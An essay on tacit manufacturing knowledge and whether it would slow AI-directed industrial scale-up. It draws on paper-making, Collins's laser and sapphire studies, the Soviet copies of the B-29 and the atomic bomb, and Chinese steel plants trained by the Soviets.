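# Tacit manufacturing knowledge as an obstacle to AI-directed industrial scale-up

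## What is tacit manufacturing knowledge, and why might it slow an AI?

Tacit manufacturing knowledge is the know-how that people use to run a production process but have not written down, and in some cases could not. Codified knowledge, by contrast, is recorded in text, drawings, recipes, data or software, which a firm can send to another site without sending a person. Tacit knowledge helps explain why factories are hard to copy. It is also a reason to doubt that a very capable AI with no hands-on experience could build up industry quickly.

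*Memories of a Dying Industry* (Krebs, 2017) gives an example of tacit manufacturing knowledge in its account of the paper-makers of Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire. One of them, Jim Patterson, used to read books on night shifts at the dry end of a paper machine, where the finished sheet winds onto a reel. As he read, he felt the turning reel for thin spots, then walked round it and adjusted the air feeds to correct them. One night the foreman caught him making the whole correction without taking his eyes off the book, and Patterson said of this ability, "I don't know how."

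The skill was worth money because the trade's test instruments were used away from the machine, and by the time a result came back the crew "had made 10 to 15 tons of rubbish". So paper-makers felt the moisture in the sheet with their fingers and listened to the vacuum, which grew louder when the pulp got wetter. One of Patterson's colleagues estimated that training the senses took seven to ten years.

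### Polanyi's claim and Collins's three kinds

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this sort of knowledge. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. He later summarized this in his book *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can keep his balance with no idea how he does it, or with a wrong idea.

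Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A skilled person attends to the whole performance (focal awareness) while relying on many small acts and clues that he notices only through their result (subsidiary awareness). If he shifts his attention to the small acts, the performance fails. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way, which is why a medical student who has learned the textbook symptoms still has to learn diagnosis at the bedside. Patterson's case goes further than the batsman's, because Patterson was thinking about neither the air feeds nor the reel.

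Polanyi anticipated two objections. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill. He agreed, but replied that people performed those acts perfectly well before anyone had studied them, and that a learner who has practised each one separately must still discover the knack of combining them. The second is that people must be able to convey skills, since they teach them. He replied that instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by discovering something the teacher did not say.

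The slogan is still ambiguous. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton asks whether "cannot tell" means "cannot tell at the moment" or "cannot ever tell". If the obstacle is temporary, patient interviewers with good instruments could write the know-how down for an AI to read, but more documents will not help if it is permanent.

The sociologist Harry Collins dealt with the ambiguity by splitting the concept. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sets out the three kinds that he had distinguished in a book of 2010:

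- **Relational tacit knowledge** is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody could have told it and did not, perhaps because it never occurred to him that the listener needed it.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is held in the trained body. Patterson's hand on the reel is a fair example.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** is held in the practice of a community. Collins's example is a master baker: a machine can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who make and eat bread.

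Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge explicit, but not the collective kind, at least "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some genius may yet prove him wrong. He also says that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner. This makes planning a factory harder, because an outsider whose process does not work cannot easily tell whether he lacks an instruction nobody thought to mention, a physical skill, or years of experience among people who know what good output looks like.

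There is a quarrel about the somatic kind that matters more here than it may seem to. Polanyi himself supplied a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that grows with the square of his speed v and shrinks as the tilt increases:

r ∝ v² / α

No human can ride by calculating this. Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might, and concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it looked. Thornton objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human cyclist knows how to ride. The objection seems right about knowledge, but for industry the useful question is Collins's, whether a machine could do the task. A gauge linked to a valve could keep a mill's paper even without anyone learning what Patterson's hand was doing.

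### What it is not

Four other obstacles look much the same from outside a factory, and each has a different remedy.

One is the trade secret. Krebs found that rival shifts sometimes kept working knowledge from each other when competing for production bonuses. Collins classes such secrets as relational tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, calls this whole category an "interloper", because the person who holds such knowledge could state it at once and the person who lacks it is merely ignorant. Taber's view is more helpful on secrets, at least, since an outsider can buy, license or steal a secret but could not have got an explanation from Patterson in any of those ways. The thing nobody thought to mention is still worth classing as tacit knowledge, because its owner may not know that he is withholding anything.

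A labour shortage means there are too few people for the work. It can occur even in a trade where every step is in the manual, and higher wages or immigration can end it. Labour shortages and the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge worsen each other, because a skill that takes years to acquire will be in short supply for years after demand jumps.

Equipment alone is not always enough to transfer a technology. The economist Hausmann points out that devices fit into shipping containers and manuals can go online, so technology ought to spread easily if it consisted only of those two things. In the early 1960s, Frogmore acquired a new type of machine, a Rotiformer, that its paper-makers did not understand. They wasted large amounts of raw material on it, tried and failed to modify it, and shut it down in the early 1970s.

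Lastly, some facts are not yet known to anyone. In Collins's early study of laboratories copying a laser, some builders used a short electrical lead because the design they copied had one, without realising that its length mattered. Collins treats this as tacit knowledge. Thornton replies that it was not knowledge, because nobody knew it. Talking to veterans will not reveal such facts, so they have to be found by experiment.

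### Some factory terms

A process recipe records the settings and order of steps for making a product, including temperatures, times, pressures and which materials go in when. Yield is the share of units made that work. In a long process, small failure rates compound. If a product takes 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of units work (0.999 to the power of 500). If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, yield rises to about 95%. A habit that isn't in the recipe but makes each step slightly more reliable can therefore determine whether a plant makes money.

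New plants seldom start at their final yield. The ramp is the period in which a plant goes from first output to its mature volume and yield. Technology transfer means getting a working production process to run at a new site, in a new firm or in a new country. It succeeds when the receiving plant makes good product, which may be long after the recipe arrives.

People raise this issue most often about fabs, the factories that make semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang divides technology into tools, instructions and "process knowledge", and expects anybody with detailed instructions but no experience of making chips to make a mess. His examples of process knowledge are how to store wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much electric current to use at different stages. These are odd examples of knowledge that is hard to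 write down, since a fab could include the current in its recipe. Much of what Wang has in mind may be relational knowledge, which is tacit because there is so much of it. His later book *Breakneck*, in a passage that Econlib quotes, comes closer to describing collective knowledge, because it locates process knowledge in people's heads and in their relationships with other technical workers.

### The argument about AI

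This section considers a purely cognitive AI, which reasons and plans at least as well as human experts but has no body and no experience working on a shop floor. It can interact with a factory only through sensors, people who follow its instructions, and machines it controls. The argument that such an AI would build industry slowly runs as follows.

1. Production depends on know-how that nobody has codified.
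2. People acquire this know-how only by hands-on practice, or by contact with others who have it.
3. An AI trained on records lacks it.
4. Acquiring it takes calendar time that thinking cannot shorten.

Therefore an industry run by such an AI would grow slowly, however good its plans.

The evidence for premise 1, that manufacturing depends on uncodified know-how, comes from close observation of people at work. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, the MIT economist Piore recalls planning a doctoral thesis that would compare the blueprints and staffing tables he expected to come with new factory equipment. He found that installation was far more improvised than he had expected. The machine's designers or vendors came to the plant and worked with the maintenance staff to get it running, then gradually handed it over to operators with less schooling. The operators developed their own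 understanding of the machine, which they had great trouble putting into words, and they often altered the equipment.

Tacit knowledge may still matter on newer paper machines, although they run faster than Frogmore's old machinery, inside enclosures, and their crews read screens. Patterson told Krebs about a crew that had trained only on a computer before starting up a new machine. One night their control screen showed a thin spot, caused by a ridge in the wire. Patterson thought anyone with a couple of years on a paper machine would have recognised the fault, but it wasn't in the crew's manual, and they did not leave the control room to look. They waited for a veteran on the day shift, who stopped the plant and changed the fabric. This is one anecdote, and Patterson had good reason to favour his own generation. Pfeiffer offers some support in *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor*,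 which finds that workers in present-day factories cope with more change, complexity and unforeseen trouble than people often assume.

The best test of premise 2, that know-how comes only through practice or contact, is a technology transfer in which documents are sent but no people go with them. Collins's laser study is one example. Economists often take the premise as given. In the model in Ide (2026), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices acquire an expert's skill by working beside that expert and cannot acquire it any other way. Because the model assumes the premise, it cannot be evidence that the premise is true, but it does show what would follow. Automating entry-level work raises output at once, but can slow later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts. An AI that automated the easy jobs first might therefore reduce its own supply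 of skilled people.

Premise 3, that an AI trained on records lacks the know-how, is close to true by definition. The more important question is whether the AI would continue to lack it, and trials of AI systems in physical work provide evidence on that. Confident predictions on this subject have a poor record. Lowney (2026), in *Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Collins both held that computers would never drive cars, Dreyfus because driving rests on bodily skill that nobody can spell out as instructions, and Collins because driving in traffic rests on social knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so machines can sometimes do what people cannot fully explain. The paper mill provides a smaller example. A notoriously deaf mill manager once told Patterson which of some 200 bearings had failed, and Patterson supposed that he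 was feeling the vibration. Large plants now fit vibration monitors to all their bearings. An AI could also manage without learning the skill itself, by employing people like Patterson and leaving the reel to them.

The conclusion about speed depends on premise 4, which can be tested against records of production ramp-ups and falling production costs. The seven to ten years quoted for training paper-makers is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of that time was due to poor teaching and waiting for promotion. British mills had no formal apprenticeship, senior men rarely explained anything, and workers could be promoted only when a vacancy opened.

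Even so, a rough calculation shows why training time would matter. Say that each skilled worker can train n novices at once, that training takes T years, and that nobody retires. The skilled workforce then multiplies by 1 + n every T years, which gives

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(1 + n)

With seven years of training and two novices per expert, the workforce doubles about every 4.4 years. Raising the number of novices per expert to ten cuts the doubling time to about two years. Keeping two novices but shortening training to one year cuts it to under eight months. Shortening training therefore speeds growth more than adding novices in these examples, but whether an AI could shorten it that much is an open question. The formula also assumes that know-how passes only from one person to another. If a machine could learn a skill once and pass it on as software, something else would limit growth.

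### Copying an industry and creating one

The four premises apply differently depending on whether the AI copies an industry that exists or creates one that does not.

When the task is to copy an existing process, somebody already has the know-how. The difficulty is finding those people, persuading them to come, getting permission from their employer or government, and working within the number of learners each can take on. A South African mill that started up a huge newsprint machine in January 1985 had four British paper-makers on hand who had watched the construction. One of them told Krebs that they knew where 90% of the pumps and motors were. An AI with money could recruit experienced people in the same way. Its superior reasoning would help little with that part of the job, and its inexperience might not be much of a hindrance.

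A new industry has no experienced workers to recruit, because the know-how does not exist until a production line has run long enough for a person or an AI to acquire it. The missing knowledge will also include plain facts about materials and machines that no one has discovered. The argument in this case depends mostly on premise 4. The AI's reasoning might also help more than it would in an existing industry, since human experts have no head start in a brand-new process.

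Real cases fall between the two. Piore thinks that operators who take over a new machine often invent a way of working that is new to them and quite possibly to the world, so even a faithful copy involves some creation. An industry can also move from one category towards the other. Wang argues that process knowledge disappears when factories close, and he admires the caretakers of Japan's Ise shrine, who tear down and rebuild its wooden building every 20 years so that the next generation learns how. The Hertfordshire paper trade had no such custom, and most of its mills have gone. A planner who wanted to restart one on the old machines would have only a few retired paper-makers and some recorded interviews to consult.

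## Why do written instructions fail to transfer a working technique?

The belief that know-how passes only through practice or personal contact owes much to two studies of physicists trying to reproduce something that already worked in another laboratory. The physicists were trained experts who had the published papers and lacked only experience with the particular apparatus. Although laboratories differ from factories, an AI planning a factory from documents would start from much the same position.

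### Building the TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British physicists learned to build a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but except at very low pressure, a discharge tends to collapse into a narrow arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the laser rather than along it, so that an arc had no time to form. The laboratory first ran the device in 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

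In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He found them by asking at each laboratory for the names of others. To check for builders outside this circle, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through applications to the Science Research Council, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. He found no eighth laboratory. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their apparatus, and later did the same at the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. He could easily tell who had succeeded because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the beam of a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

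Collins spoke to nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. The informant also had to have the skill himself. Physicists twice tried and failed to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

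Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders went back or telephoned again. One British group, which entered the field too late to be included in the sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, they could not find out why, and they gave up.

### A lead that was too long

The short lead that some builders copied without knowing its purpose is the easiest of the missing details to explain. A large capacitor stores the charge for each pulse and releases it through a lead to the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows this lead as a line of arbitrary length, as if the length of the wire had no effect. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) warns its electronics students in laboratory notes that this is roughly true only for very short wires. Longer wires have more inductance, which opposes changes in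 current.

The capacitor was big and heavy, so a physicist working from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That made the lead too long, Collins explains, and its inductance was then too high for the laser to work. The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. When a capacitor C discharges through an inductance L, and resistance is small, the current takes a time t to reach its peak:

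t ≈ (π/2) × √(LC)

If a long lead quadruples the inductance, the pulse takes twice as long to build up. The design depended on the pulse being too short for an arc to form.

Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser saw a metal framework that held the capacitor close to the top electrode, and they built one like it when they got home. The experts also overlooked details that mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only previous experience had let him see why that laser worked.

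Builders could also go wrong by following a document too closely. One version of the laser had electrodes with a curved profile. The laboratory that developed it supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but they didn't specify how closely a builder had to follow them.

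### Measuring how long a sapphire rings

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to match a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Sapphire was a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

Q describes how slowly an object stops ringing after somebody strikes it. A good bell has a high Q and a lump of putty has a very low one. If the object vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes a time τ to shrink to about 37% of its starting size, then

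Q = π × f × τ

The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸, which means a τ of about 53 minutes. Until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷, or under seven minutes. (Collins writes of ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he read Q as a number of seconds.)

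To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread, pumps out the air around it, sets it ringing with an electric field and watches the vibration fade. The crystal can lose energy through friction at the thread or the clamp, to the remaining air, or to the thread itself if the thread vibrates in step with the crystal. Nearly every mistake therefore gives a reading that is too low, and an experimenter who gets a low reading cannot easily tell whether the crystal or the technique is at fault.

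About twenty years passed between the Moscow measurements and the first success elsewhere, though Collins speaks only of "some years of effort" at universities that included Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia. The Cold War also contributed to the delay by keeping ties between Russian and Western scientists weak, as did the Moscow group by letting people think that its crystals might be special ones developed for the military.

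In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions without getting a reading above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group still believed him because they had watched him work.

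Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. The group worked 90 hours over a further week and then measured a Q of over 10⁸. They got a similar result from an American-grown crystal, which showed that success did not depend on the Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### What the visitors learned

Collins sorts what people can pass on by personal contact into five kinds of knowledge.

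Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps back or a journal has no room to print. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British laboratories concealed knowledge from visitors more subtly, by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, since a visitor would not think to ask about many of the important points.

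Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner focus on different variables, so the expert does not mention what the learner does not ask about. The Glasgow group had hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for a full-scale detector. Checkhov made his as short as he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He also halved the two and a half hours that Glasgow spent pumping out air before each run, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement, so he could try many more set-ups. Either point would fit in one sentence of a paper. The Moscow team had even published a diagram showing a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic.

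Experts can convey some knowledge only by pointing or demonstrating, and Collins calls this ostensive knowledge. The thread needed a film of grease where it touched the crystal. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues gave this instruction and even suggested pork fat, but nobody could put the right amount into words. The thread stuck and slipped if there was too little grease, and the crystal wobbled if there was too much. After practice, one of the Glasgow physicists could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left.

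Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that the expert does not realise is important and that the learner picks up by imitation. The short lead on the laser fits this description, and greasing the thread partly does. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead of using lard. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, then found by trial and error that only some people had the right skin for it. They began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

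Collins calls the last kind uncognized or uncognizable knowledge. It covers abilities that people cannot spell out, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins does not think any of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science, which they had learned long before they saw a laser. In his laser paper's example of this language, a pupil learning algebra must already know that x means the same thing in chalk as in ink, yet can stand for a different number in the next problem. Collins argues that no list of rules would cover every use.

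These categories overlap, and Collins puts the greasing under three of them. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of his later book, places both the laser and the sapphire under relational tacit knowledge, which people could in principle write down. That seems right for most of the details above, though the feel for grease comes close to a bodily skill. The two best-known demonstrations of tacit knowledge in physics are therefore mainly about things that somebody could have recorded, had anyone known they were worth recording. This doesn't show whether a machine could recover them without a visit.

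The visits also taught the Glasgow group how hard the measurement was. Their leader said they learned patience most of all. They had tended to accept a value of Q after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed it. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how difficult their work was. In his invented example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven runs of two hours each. Somebody copying a factory needs less persuading that the process works, because its products are on sale, but would still benefit from knowing how many failures to expect before changing approach.

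### How far the two cases can be pushed

Collins's sample of seven laboratories is very small and was not chosen at random. He describes his case as untypical of science and probably unusually suitable for making his point, because the field was new and much of the skill lay in visible apparatus. He also found laboratories by asking builders to name other builders. He could therefore have missed a laboratory that contradicted him by succeeding from the journals alone, because its members might not have known any other builders.

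The three cross-checks were meant to catch such a laboratory, but they found only three, four and one of the seven. Suppose that an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the others and that the checks were independent. The chance that it escaped all three is then

4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 21%

So the survey makes a lone success from written sources unlikely but does not rule it out.

A bigger problem is that the early articles' authors may have withheld information deliberately. If they did, their readers' failure doesn't show what a full and honest set of instructions could do. In 1974 Collins thought the articles were little more than priority claims, and some of the physicists told him the articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. In the 2021 interview he remembered "very good information" in the journals. The 1974 account deserves more weight because he wrote it within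 a few years of the events.

A later article provided a fairer test because it gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins described the attempt in 1974, he did not yet know how it would end. In a later passage quoted by Commoncog, he includes papers this detailed among those that were not enough without personal contact. However, the passage doesn't give the number of attempts, and the one attempt described in 1974 no longer tested documents alone once the laboratory had called the authors.

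The ease of telephoning also weakens the evidence because people who can easily get help will usually ask for it. Every successful builder had asked for help, but that does not prove he needed it. Collins accepts that somebody could have reinvented the laser without even reading the literature. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. The sapphire measurement may also have been reproduced independently. In July 1999, within weeks of the Glasgow result, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had matched the Russian values using a tungsten wire. Collins gives no further details, so it is hard to know how independent the work was.

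The inductance was also well understood. The laser builders were physicists, and once one of them suspected the lead, he could calculate its effect or try a shorter one. But an indefinite number of variables might matter in such an experiment, and they had little theory to guide the search. One scientist who helped develop the advanced version told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. A careful reasoner might have caught the lead by checking every wire for stray inductance, but it is much less obvious how anyone could have deduced the right amount of lard.

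The cases therefore support the claim that when the people running a process do not fully understand it, their instructions will have gaps that neither they nor their readers can see. Watching somebody do the work is often a quick way to fill those gaps, but it is not the only way. The people who first built the laser and first measured the sapphire had nobody to watch, so they relied on trial and error, which is slower but still open to a newcomer who has the apparatus and the patience.

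### How a knack becomes routine

Techniques that once needed an expert do not always stay that way. Collins describes four routes by which they become routine.

People who work together gradually notice what they had failed to tell each other. This deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge, and it can happen quite fast once they meet. As science advances, researchers can also recognise a previously unnoticed habit as a variable, which somebody can then write down for strangers. Alternatively, the skill can stay tacit but spread by contact until so many people have it that a newcomer can easily find a teacher. Finally, an engineer can build the skill into a "turnkey" device, which works when the user switches it on.

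Amateurs now build TEA lasers at home. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) calls them "dead easy to make" and describes the work of Les Wright, a hobbyist who demonstrates his designs on video. Hackaday's *Got Junk?*, also about his work, explains that the capacitors he uses suit the job because they add very little inductance. Physicists in 1971 had to learn this from a visit, but now it can be read on a hobby website. The comparison is not exact, because Wright's lasers use nitrogen or air instead of carbon dioxide, but it fits the second route well, and video lets viewers see at least part of what they once had to travel to see.

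By 1974, two Canadian firms had bought rights to versions of the laser and were manufacturing it for turnkey sale. Even these manufacturers did not work from paper alone. Along with the engineers' drawings, they received continuing advice from the laboratories that had developed the lasers. Their customers needed much less help. The only British laboratory to have bought one, Collins reports, did so after trying and failing to build its own, and it still could not build one after the purchase.

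## What decided how fast countries could copy foreign industries?

A country copying a foreign industry may start with documents describing the process, hardware it has bought or captured, or people who have done the work. It usually also has to find capital, materials and suppliers, so it is hard to tell how much of a delay came from missing know-how.

British law forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, after an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. His case suggests that one experienced person can be enough to start copying an industry. But Slater brought memorized designs as well as practical skill, and a good set of drawings might have supplied the designs.

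### Copying a bomber from captured aircraft

Near the end of the Second World War, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which kept them. Stalin told the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to shelve his own heavy bomber and copy the B-29. Within two years, the Soviet Union had flyable replicas, named the Tu-4, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. When three of them flew over a Moscow air show, Western observers hoped they were the three missing B-29s, but then a passenger version flew past too. The Soviet Union eventually built 850 copies, according to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, which reports on a 12-year investigation by the Smithsonian Institution.

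Tupolev's team had no American drawings, so it produced about 105,000 of its own, and some 900 factories and research institutes took part in the work. The engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another whole as a reference and used the third for test flights and crew training, according to Warfare History Network. A captured machine is more useful here than a document because it includes details that nobody thought to write down. The physicists who gave their lasers too long a lead would have avoided that mistake if they had had a working laser to measure.

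Having a B-29 to copy did not show Soviet engineers how to make its materials. Soviet industry had to put unfamiliar alloys into production, and its mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses. MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-4*, a company blog post and so a weak source, says the American skin was 1/16 of an inch (about 1.6 mm) thick, while Tupolev varied his between 0.8 and 1.8 mm to suit the metal he could get. He also fitted Soviet engines, cannon and radios. The Tu-4 was therefore a less exact copy than its reputation suggests. Tupolev's engineers had to decide which changes were safe, and they could do so because they had designed large aircraft before.

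### Copying a bomb from stolen documents

The Soviet atomic bomb project had excellent documents but no bomb to take apart. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

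MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from this history, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. If design stopped and the designers died without training successors, the surviving documents would not be enough. A later government could still get the bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of it. In that sense, they say, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* suggests that a halt of about two generations might be long enough.

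Part of their evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to do an extra stage of production on site, but MacKenzie attributes more of it to practical jobs that had looked simple. However, the Americans were creating a new industry, so their staffing is weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing one.

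MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country counted as fully experienced designers. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the American intelligence journal *Studies in Intelligence*, puts the number at 50 even at the height of the Cold War, and says that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer takes about ten years. These figures deserve some caution, because they rest largely on what designers say about their own profession, and designers who expected a ban on testing had reason to stress the value of their judgement.

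The lengths of the national programmes are firmer evidence, but they had several causes. The Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that producing the fissile material took a massive effort. Four years was also much faster than most Americans had expected. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that American intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, that the general who ran the American project predicted 20 years, and that President Truman expected the Soviets never to build one.

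Dennis adds cases in which documents did not seem to help much. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. This is weak evidence about copying, because they were trying to make weapons quite unlike the existing ones. Pakistan is a better case. If news reports are right, China gave it blueprints and enough fissile material for two bombs in 1982, and Dennis judges that this hardly sped up its programme. A shortage of material cannot explain that. However, Dennis had no access to classified records and relied on press accounts.

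### Three physicists and a library

An American experiment in the 1960s gives some reason to think that people can learn a lot from documents. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the Livermore laboratory had three young physicists design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, to test whether a small nation could do the same. Livermore chose them because they knew nothing about the subject. They worked part-time for three years on the project, called the Nth Country Experiment, and submitted a design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

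This result makes Oppenheimer's guess of about six theorists look more reasonable. The work on paper needed few people, even inexperienced ones, once they knew that a bomb was possible. But the physicists had help that a foreign team would have lacked. When they wanted a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers they never met calculated the outcome and sent it back, so the physicists could learn from tests without running them.

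Nobody built the design, either. Nautilus concludes from the experiment that access to fissile material was what limited other countries. The experiment is evidence that designing the weapon was not the main barrier, but it does not show whether materials or manufacturing skill would have delayed a real programme longer, because the physicists needed neither.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede several points that weaken the uninvention argument. A later builder of nuclear weapons would know from earlier programmes how hard the task was, and could draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. The builder might also settle for a crude weapon, and they say South Africa's small programme took such short cuts to some extent. Their counter-example is Iraq, which bought foreign equipment more successfully than most but was still learning to operate it when it lost the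 Gulf War in 1991.

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. That fits the cases well, but neither he nor MacKenzie and Spinardi can say how many of the Soviet Union's four years were due to missing tacit knowledge. To estimate that, one would want to compare many similar factories that received the same machines, only some of which also received instruction.

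### Chinese steel plants with and without Soviet training

A political quarrel between China and the Soviet Union created almost exactly this comparison. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build large industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. The steel projects comprised 304 plants, which were to duplicate 14 Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, then training from Soviet experts, who would stay for three years on average. Deliveries ran late, so China started the plants on old domestic equipment. In July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines. By then 98 plants had received both the machinery and the training, 91 had received only the machinery, and 115 had received neither.

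Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the three groups for four decades, using the Chinese steel association's annual reports on each plant. They argue that luck determined what each plant received. For example, three plants were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace works in Volgograd. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace intended for one of them. The experts set out late because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and Moscow recalled the experts when they had trained staff at only one plant. An American observer, Clark, visited all three plants in the early 1960s.

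| Plant | Soviet furnace | Soviet training | What Clark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou | yes | yes | systematic quality control and high-quality steel |
| Tangshan | yes | no | modern equipment, workers copying Soviet products unthinkingly, enormous scrap |
| Taiyuan | no | no | equipment like that of a 1930s factory |

To measure the average effect, Giorcelli and Li estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is

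log output = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × M + γ(τ) × K + error

M is 1 for a plant that received Soviet machinery and 0 otherwise, K is 1 for a plant that also received training, and τ is the number of years since the plant received the transfer or was supposed to receive it. The plant effect controls for lasting differences between plants, and the year effect controls for changes that affected all plants at once. β therefore measures the effect of the machinery, and γ measures the additional effect of training. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, quality and workforces, and their output had followed parallel trends.

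Machinery alone made no significant difference to output for the first two years. The gain then grew to 12.0% in the seventh year, shrank, and was no longer significant after 20 years. Training added 7.9% on top of the machinery within two years, 19.1% within 20 years and 48.7% after 40, or about 1% a year if spread evenly over the four decades. Productivity followed much the same pattern.

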